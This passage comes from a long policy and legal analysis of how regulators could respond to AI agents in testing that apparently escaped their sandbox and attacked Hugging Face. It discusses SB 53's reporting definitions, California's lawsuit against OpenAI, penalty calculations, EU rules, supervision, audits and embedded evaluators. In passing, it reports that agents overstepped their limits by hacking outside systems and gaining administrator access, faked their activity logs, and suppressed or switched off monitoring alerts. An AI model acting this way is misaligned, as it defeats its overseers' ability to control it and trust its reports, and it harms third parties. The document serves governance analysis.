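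Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. The subpoena allowed the state to choose its own questions and dates.

### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" and defines four kinds. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the definition with what the public knew about the breach in July. Three of the four require actual harm to people or, in one case, very large property damage. The table applies each part of the definition to the breach. "Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone stealing the model would need.

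| Type of incident | Harm or risk required | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below either figure |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
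| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The event fits the clause on loss of control almost perfectly, except that the clause requires "death or bodily injury". Only the clause on deception could have applied, and only if all of its conditions were met.

One condition is that the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena noted that they might simply have used every available means to solve their task. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes this condition easier to meet.

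The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion covers tests that try to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skill and didn't intend the agents to leave the sandbox. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, which seems too broad a reading. Arnold and Llerena think this condition about evaluations was arguably met.

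The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the breach resembled both. A supporter of reporting could argue that if 700 agents can attack a company before their developer notices, a much worse attack has become more likely. Arnold and Llerena argue, however, that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential for harm, and that a breach with no injuries and limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties.

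Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the text didn't require it. His office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That view wouldn't bind a court, but if the state later sued a developer for not reporting a similar breach, the developer's lawyers would certainly quote it.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already included both.

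According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. Their 72-hour deadline would therefore have made no difference even if their laws had been in force in July, because it applies only to incidents that meet the definition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition. It covered a model acting without a user's request, and serious failures of a developer's controls, if the incident gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The breach would have fitted that definition more easily, but New York dropped it when it moved its law closer to California's.

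State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Wiener is not neutral about his own bill, and an annual audit might have missed a flaw in one test environment. But an auditor would at least have had a right to examine OpenAI's controls, whereas METR and Redwood needed the company's permission.

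### OpenAI's request to extend the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

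OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, because the agents got past the company's controls and reached customer data. It would cover less of what happened inside OpenAI, where California alleges that agents also compromised infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Such an incident need not put any outside organization's data at risk, but it may be a better warning of what the agents could do next.

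Arnold and Llerena proposed a wider duty, under which developers would have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has occurred, along with unexpected behavior that reveals advanced abilities or a security failure. Officials could revise the list by regulation and demand further details. This would increase the number of reports. To reduce the burden, Arnold and Llerena would let developers report less urgent events periodically, so that engineers could deal with an incident before writing about it.

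OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act, and it led to no legislation in 2026. Calvin wrote that he welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. A less generous explanation is that OpenAI expected stricter rules and wanted to propose the wording itself. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a duty to disclose such attacks, and 15 attorneys general had threatened to act. The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed.

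### Models in testing under the EU AI Act

European law is also unclear about models that aren't yet on the market. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service, so a developer could argue that the AI Office has no authority over internal tests of an unreleased model.

But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may come from developing those models. That duty would mean little if everything before a release were exempt. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines support the wider reading because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and no EU court appears to have settled the question.

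On one reading that reconciles the two provisions, a developer must look after a model from the start of training if it later sells that model in the EU. The Act would then not cover a model that never goes on sale, however dangerous it was in the laboratory. Nobody could be sure during a test whether the Act applied, because that would depend on a later business decision.

The Hugging Face breach involved both situations. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would struggle to use the exclusion for that model but could still use it for the unreleased one. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI hadn't planned a test there, and it would be odd to treat an accident as testing.

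OpenAI has separate commitments under the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Violating the code does not automatically violate the AI Act, and the Commission could not yet impose fines when the agents escaped.

### California's complaint

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. OpenAI is one of the state's most valuable businesses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta did not hesitate to file the suit, although the theory of deterrence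 would suggest that an attorney general in his position might well have.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. The state says OpenAI deliberately removed protections during experiments while assuring the public that they were under strict control and constant oversight. In the weeks before the attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organizations' resources. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

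The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but they would still be relevant to what OpenAI knew, since a company that has lost control of its agents many times can't easily claim to be surprised when it happens again.

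The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) puts this accusation at the center of the case. The lawsuit came 47 days after the subpoena of 30 September, and large companies often take longer than that to produce internal records. Only the two sides have seen the correspondence that would show whether OpenAI was slow or unwilling.

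California could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas without filing a lawsuit. A lawsuit also brings the state before a judge, and as a party to the case it can question witnesses under oath and demand documents. If the state lacks evidence because OpenAI withheld it, suing is one way to get it.

OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively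 with the attorney general, which contradicts the claim that it stonewalled him.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, but a company can't usually defend itself by showing that its rivals behaved as badly. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic. OpenAI may therefore be only the first developer that California sues.

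#### The two legal claims

The state's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* had already told developers that this law covers them and that the legislature deliberately wrote it broadly. A practice can be fraudulent under the law if it is likely to mislead the public, and the state doesn't have to show that any customer lost money. For this claim, the state would compare OpenAI's public promises about monitoring with the company's internal records.

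A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. The obvious candidates are laws against unauthorized computer access, but these generally require intent, and nobody claims that OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The complaint uses the word "knowingly" for the decision to develop the models without safeguards, which does not establish that OpenAI intended the unauthorized access.

SB 53 could in principle be another such law. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. Accounts of the case by the Associated Press, Xinhua and IBTimes UK don't describe a claim under SB 53 either. The state may still argue that OpenAI's practices were unlawful partly because they breached SB 53, but that is evidently not its main claim.

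SB 53 is more relevant to the case than its reporting threshold suggests, because it also requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its framework, the state could seek up to $1 million for a single violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state would have to prove what the framework required, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how hard that could be. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI's statements were misleading without tying each one to catastrophic risk.

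The second claim is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community or a considerable number of people share. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. OpenAI could reply that the agents entered specific computer systems, whose owners can sue for their own losses, and that the attack on Hugging Face is over.

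California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. But lead paint was still on the walls when that case reached court. To show a continuing danger from OpenAI's tests, the state will have to rely on later incidents and on the company's admission of how often it had lost control.

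### What California could win

The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A penalty of that size would deter almost nothing a large developer might want to do.

A court could count differently, and the total depends almost entirely on how it counts. The table multiplies several possible counts by two defendants and $2,500. The figure for attacker actions comes from Hugging Face's technical account, and the number of customers is invented.

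| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action in that attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading safety statement | 1 million | $5 billion |

California's courts decide case by case what counts as one violation. In 1973 the state's supreme court counted one violation for each person whom salesmen had misled, rather than one for each lie. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had counted around 240,000 individual communications, such as brochures, as violations and charged $1,250 for each, half the maximum.

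These precedents give the state a reason to stress OpenAI's statements as well as its agents' actions, because a reassuring sentence on a website may have reached millions of people, while losses of control number in the dozens. The judge must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how wealthy the defendant is, and can set the penalty for each violation well below $2,500. A $5 billion penalty is therefore a theoretical maximum, and OpenAI would certainly challenge anything close to it as excessive.

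#### Court orders and surrendered profits

An injunction could cost OpenAI more than the penalties. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to use monitoring systems and secure test environments. If a developer with $30 billion in turnover expected a new model to bring in $3 billion a year, a month's delay for court-ordered work would cost it about $250 million in sales, more than 600 times the $400,000 penalty.

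Such an order also applies to future conduct, so the state wouldn't need to start again after the next escape. But a judge has to write it precisely enough for OpenAI to know what it must do. "Adequate safeguards" is too vague, and a list of technical measures may be out of date in a year. The FTC's experience with Facebook suggests that an outside monitor helps only if the order requires the monitor to check the right things. The fixed penalty for disobeying is also small. It is up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately, so a breach lasting a year would bring at most about $2.2 million. Managers probably worry more about a judge's power to hold their company in contempt.

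California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. In theory this is the most direct deterrent, because it removes the gain, g, from the compliance condition. But the state would have to work out what the gain was, and an internal test earns no revenue. The state might argue that OpenAI released products sooner because it saved time on security, or that customers bought subscriptions because they believed its promises. Either way, the state would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and a company that spends more than it earns could argue that it had no profits to surrender.

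Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter a week after filing. No court appears to have ruled on any part of the case by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days from service to respond, so a ruling by then would have been unusual.

### Other suits and inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the breach, over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly caused to its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. Personal liability could affect a manager's decisions in a way that a fine on the company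 doesn't, although the state would have to prove Altman's own part in the harm.

By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The suits add to OpenAI's legal costs but would do little to make its internal tests safer, because they concern a product in public use.

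Four non-profit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm from systems they can't reliably control. It describes incidents involving companies other than OpenAI, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police. If true, those allegations support OpenAI's point that its rivals have the same problem.

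The groups ask only for an injunction, since private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. They first have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, a requirement California voters added in 2004. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff and money to respond to an unfair practice. If the groups succeed, the court could order changes at all five companies, which a court could not do in a state suit against just one of them.

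A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed at the end of September that the agency is also investigating several large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

### Explanations for OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards

OpenAI changed several practices in August. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Bonta hadn't yet announced his investigation, and his lawsuit was three months away, so neither can have caused these steps unless OpenAI expected them.

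Legal pressure may have prompted the steps OpenAI announced. In a letter that arrived on 3 August, 15 attorneys general explicitly threatened action, and Florida had already sued. But the steps only partly match what the attorneys general asked for. They wanted OpenAI to stop tests of advanced hacking. OpenAI instead paused some training and said this was not a pause on research. Its promise of better-isolated environments is closer to their demand that it show it could run such tests safely.

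OpenAI also had its own reasons to act. If agents gained administrator-level access to its critical systems, as California alleges, a stronger sandbox protects OpenAI's own property, and the company might have built one without a regulator. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and OpenAI needs to keep its staff. According to The Next Web, Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested another motive, that OpenAI gets to advertise how powerful its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down.

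OpenAI's disclosures are slightly easier to interpret. On 20 July, one day before it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped and posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. SB 53 probably required neither disclosure, but outsiders had already seen the result in both cases. However, OpenAI hadn't disclosed a May incident in which its agents allegedly hijacked a German website, and the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September. This is consistent with OpenAI disclosing what others are likely to discover. It is also possible that OpenAI didn't know about the German incident, given how late it noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

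The clearest effect of enforcement is that the state learns more about incidents. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control, and investigators obtained a figure of more than 80. If both numbers count the same kind of event, the state learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI hadn't voluntarily disclosed. An authority's power to demand answers has this benefit whether or not OpenAI tested its models more safely as a result.

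The state's use of the figure could discourage other developers from being candid. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones. A rival that has counted its own losses of control may now hesitate to record the total. California's best answer is that it sued OpenAI over what the company allegedly concealed, but a developer's lawyer may mainly notice that the complaint includes the number OpenAI admitted.

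Some evidence suggests that the August safeguards weren't enough. In early October, days after the subpoena, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The complaint cites this as proof of continuing danger. But the report could equally mean that better monitoring had found a problem that already existed, just as reported injuries can rise after an inspection.

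Comparing developers might eventually isolate the lawsuit's effect. Anthropic and Meta have had similar incidents, and neither faces a suit from California's attorney general. If OpenAI tightened its testing much more than they did in 2027, the lawsuit would be a plausible reason. But Anthropic and Meta also know about the lawsuit, and if all three companies improved together, the comparison couldn't distinguish general deterrence from the industry learning from that summer's incidents.

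## Enforcement strategies compared with reliance on the statute

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and California has sued the company under older laws. A legislature could respond by writing better duties, or by giving more power and money to the officials who enforce the existing ones. The table compares five strategies that combine these two responses in different proportions.

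| Strategy | How it changes conduct | What it assumes | Main cost | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise duties with high penalties | Companies know what to do and fear a large fine | Legislators know which precautions work, and somebody will notice a breach | Rules that go out of date | Late and thin training-data summaries in the EU |
| A few prominent prosecutions | One case warns every developer | Other developers believe they could be next | Years of litigation and the risk of a bad precedent | Fines at American paper mills |
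| Escalating sanctions that begin with persuasion | Companies cooperate to avoid harsher treatment | Officials can tell cooperation from stalling, and can credibly escalate | Skilled staff and many rounds of negotiation | Changes by Apple, Meta and Google under the Digital Markets Act |
| Continuing supervision | Officials see problems early and demand changes | Officials understand what they see and stay independent | Permanent teams of specialists | Riskier lending by Texas thrifts that lost oversight |
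| Independent audits or licensed private regulators | Outsiders check what the company claims | Companies can't shop for a lenient checker | Audit fees, and officials to oversee the auditors | False reports by Gujarat's auditors until researchers changed who paid them |

### The case for relying on the statute

A company with a clear legal duty knows what it must do before anything goes wrong. Suppose a law requires developers to test the final version of each model for dangerous biological knowledge, finish at least 14 days before release, and publish the result. An engineer can schedule that test. Even without an inspector on site, a manager who wants to skip it has to ask colleagues to break a rule they can all read.

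A statutory duty also stays the same until the legislature changes it, even when the officials who enforce it change. Iowa's office sent the August letter from 15 Republican attorneys general to OpenAI. In November, Democrats won that office and those in Georgia, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues. The new attorneys general may care more or less about AI safety than their predecessors, and a company can't plan its testing around an election.

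A precisely worded law limits officials as well as companies. In an industry with a handful of large developers, an attorney general could use a vague law to punish one that had criticized the governor, or overlook a breach by one that had donated to the governor's campaign. If the law states exactly what developers must do, a judge can dismiss a politically motivated case, and voters can see when officials ignore a real breach.

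Courts and customers can also rely on a clear statutory duty without a regulator's help. A bank that buys access to a model can require the statutory test in its contract and stop paying if the developer skips it. An insurer can ask for proof of the test before offering cover.

High penalties add to the pressure on developers to comply and take few resources to write into law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill in June 2026 with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated a skipped test as a violation that continued until the developer ran it, the maximum fine would exceed a $200 million gain after 200 days, while California's fine for a single violation would stay capped at $1 million.

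These are good arguments, but customers can act only on breaches they know about, and legislatures can change course as readily as prosecutors. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notices. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements," Broadband Breakfast reports.

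### Principles first and rules later

Precise duties work only if the people drafting them know what to require. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that legislators mostly don't know this yet for AI. They describe a spectrum from broad principles, such as a duty to keep models safe and secure, to specific rules, such as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but officials need more time and skill to enforce them.

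Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' expertise. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its model is safe enough. Regulators would add rules as good practice emerged. They could set some rules from the start, such as a list of the information developers must report.

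The proposal by Schuett and colleagues rests on seven assumptions. Three are that the risks are changing quickly, that safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Three more are that developers' interests differ from the public's, that regulators know less than the companies, and that the companies are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. The last, and most debatable, is that regulators can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can write rules for them.

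The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives some support to that last assumption. California would have had to argue about what OpenAI meant by "in conjunction with" in its own documents. Under a broad duty to keep risks acceptable, officials could have asked directly whether the model needed the extra safeguards. They would still have needed OpenAI's test records and enough expertise to read them. A state that adopted broad principles but postponed hiring experts would therefore have a vague, unenforced law.

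American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, starting with concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts and moving towards principles. Schuett and colleagues accept that rules could also come first for AI if effective safety measures already existed, people outside the companies could improve them as well as the companies could, and legal certainty were a main goal.

### The case for relying on enforcement

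Legislators can't list every dangerous event in advance, but an investigator can ask about events they didn't foresee. California allegedly learned of dozens of undisclosed losses of control at OpenAI by asking.

An authority can also treat companies differently based on how they behave, while a statute places the same duty on honest and dishonest developers. The most direct evidence for this view is that the Texas thrifts took more risks when supervision weakened.

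The cheapest enforcement strategy is to bring a few prominent prosecutions. A state needs one team of lawyers rather than a permanent inspectorate, and every large developer will read the complaint. But prosecutors usually hear about a breach only after it has become public, so this strategy is weakest against hidden breaches. The deterrent effect of a single case may fade quickly, as it did at the paper mills.

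Prosecutions also let courts set the standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first rules for AI development, and that the peculiar facts of the first case would shape those rules. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so companies might wait years for a precedent and then get a bad one. Ball is writing about negligence suits over customers' misuse of a model, but a judge who hears a state's lawsuit faces the same technical questions.

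Enforcement gets most of its tools from statutes, which give investigators the power to demand documents, require companies to keep them, define breaches and set fines. Without such a statute, even an expert body like the UK's AI Security Institute has to rely on developers' cooperation. Clear duties also make cases cheaper to bring. An official can prove in an afternoon that a company failed to publish a document, but a case about "adequate safeguards" may take two years and require expert witnesses on both sides.

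Statutes depend on enforcement just as much. The largest developers mostly did not comply with the EU's training-data duty until fines were about to become possible. Legislators can also learn from investigations what to write next. If every developer answers the AI Office's questions about outside evaluators with the same uninformative paragraph, the office will know which details a future rule should require.

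### Persuasion backed by harsher sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if a company doesn't respond. They pictured the sanctions as a pyramid. Most of a regulator's work is at the base and consists of advice and warnings. Fines come higher up, then criminal penalties, and at the top the regulator can close the business by withdrawing its license.

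The reasoning comes partly from game theory. Punishment is expensive and makes companies defensive, so both sides do better if the company complies and the regulator is lenient. But a company will cheat if it expects leniency whatever it does. The regulator therefore cooperates first, and its persuasion works because the company knows the regulator will punish cheating. If the company returns to compliance, the regulator forgives it.

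The EU's AI Office has a fairly complete enforcement pyramid, from informal talks up to limits on sales. Under SB 53, California has few options between a phone call and a lawsuit, and the lawsuit leads to a fine that a large developer would hardly notice. The state's general laws add a court order near the top of the pyramid, but the state has to persuade a judge to grant it.

Escalating sanctions step by step takes time. Meta's successive changes to its advertising in Europe took more than two years. If each of four steps takes three months, a developer can sell a model for a year before it faces the harshest sanction, and by then it may have replaced the model. That delay is tolerable for intrusive advertising but not for a model that might help somebody make a weapon. When the danger is severe, an authority could start with one of the harsher sanctions, though it would then have to act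 on weaker evidence.

Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation," in which each company writes its own safety rules, the regulator approves them and the state punishes breaches. SB 53 looks much like this, except that the regulator doesn't approve the rules. If California had reviewed OpenAI's framework before it took effect, an official could have asked OpenAI to clarify the ambiguous sentence about safeguards, which might have prevented the later dispute.

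### Supervision inside the company

Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff and question new products before they go on sale. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes extending this approach to AI. The law would forbid companies to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision. Officials could then ask for anything relevant and choose how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or, in extreme cases, revoking a license.

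Supervisors could see models that a developer uses internally and hasn't announced, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. They could also spread good practice between companies that don't talk to each other. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may act arbitrarily, defer to the industry, leave companies unsure how to comply, or become targets for hackers. In his longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts supervision only if the goal is important enough to justify the risk of giving officials so much discretion.

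The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* uses bank supervision to estimate the staff and cost required. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight most important American bank groups. At that rate, five AI developers would need 75 to 100 people, compared with about 71 in the AI Office's two enforcement teams. At a full cost of $250,000 per person, the total would be $19 million to $25 million a year. If the developers shared the bill, each would pay at most $5 million, or 1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

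These officials would mostly read regular reports and check how the company manages risk. They would investigate further when something looked odd, for example by trying to repeat a surprising safety test. The essay argues that they could do much of this remotely, as British bank supervisors do, and visit the company's offices to inspect the model itself.

Unlike bank risk, the safety of an AI model has no agreed measure. The essay takes this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules, but the lack of a measure also makes a supervisor's judgment harder to check, because a developer that disagrees can't point to a number. Supervisors also depend on the information a company collects for them, so they may not find out if two managers privately agree to skip a test.

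The speed of AI agents is another difficulty. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that reviewing events afterwards stops working as a way to manage risk when AI acts on its own. Microsoft helped fund their research, which mostly concerns businesses that use AI in areas such as finance. But the attack on Hugging Face was over within days, and a supervisor who read quarterly summaries would have missed it.

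Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further and suggests that regulators could eventually approve the riskiest training runs and releases in advance. Developers would then have to prove that they had run their tests, so officials would not have to discover missing ones. However, if officials were slow, they would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

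### Audits and licensed private regulators

Audits need fewer officials because private firms do the checking. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. If a breach is equally likely on any day, an average of six months would pass before the next annual audit. The June draft of the federal bill would have cut that to three months by requiring audits every six months. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the auditors would have needed certification from CAISI, the federal testing body. The draft would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast.

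Under the Illinois law, an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. Certification addresses this weakness, because CAISI could have withdrawn a careless auditor's certificate, provided it had enough staff to notice the carelessness.

Ball would give private bodies a larger role. A government commission would license several of them to write safety standards and audit developers annually. Developers could choose whether to join a body and which one. Those that met the standards would receive protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects competition to keep costs down and produce better methods, including automated monitoring by AI.

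Developers could choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would remove the protection from all of its clients. A careful company would therefore avoid a regulator with careless clients. This might work well in an industry with hundreds of companies, but with three private regulators and five large developers, each regulator would have one or two large clients and could lose half its income or more if one left. If all five developers chose the same regulator, the commission might also hesitate to remove the whole industry's protection.

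Losing the protection penalizes a developer only by what the protection is worth to it. If a developer expected to pay $50 million a year in misuse claims without the protection, losing it for a year would cost about $50 million, which wouldn't deter a breach worth $200 million. Ball's scheme would also leave companies liable when a model escapes from internal use and harms others. Consumer-protection laws would still apply to them, so California could still have brought its main claim against OpenAI.

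### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI invited in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has gone furthest. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), it gave six researchers from METR laptops, office space and the same internal tools that its risk-assessment teams use. They can talk to staff freely about most subjects, but not customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

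Accenture, the consulting firm that was the first evaluator Anthropic announced, is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they do other significant business with.

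OpenAI began with a pilot in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked with its internal systems for three weeks from 21 July. They found several new weaknesses in how the company monitors its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public.

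On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements are welcome but fall short of the access Altman promised.

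Formal access helps little if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

These evaluators may detect more than most regulators could, but they can't fine a developer or stop a release. Their only sanction is publicity, and the developer can end the arrangement. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a contract binds a company least when a decision worth years of work is at stake, because the company can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. The paper recommends that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of doing business. A developer that dismissed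 its evaluators would then lose money even if no law required outside evaluation.

### One skipped test under five strategies

In an invented example, a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge. It plans to release a model on 1 March 2028. On 20 February a rival announces a similar model, and managers drop the test. Skipping it is worth $200 million to the company. The developer claims in its report on the model that it followed its framework. A few engineers know that it didn't, and the model causes no visible harm. The table shows what might happen under each strategy.

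| Strategy | What it would detect | When | Likely sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise duties with high penalties | A missing result, but not an invented one | 1 March, if the law requires publication | A fine, if an authority sues |
| A few prominent prosecutions | The skipped test, if an engineer talks or the model causes harm | Perhaps late 2028, with a judgment years later | A fine, a court order and bad publicity |
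| Escalating sanctions | The skipped test, if an official asks for the records | Perhaps May or June | An order to run the test, then fines, then limits on sales |
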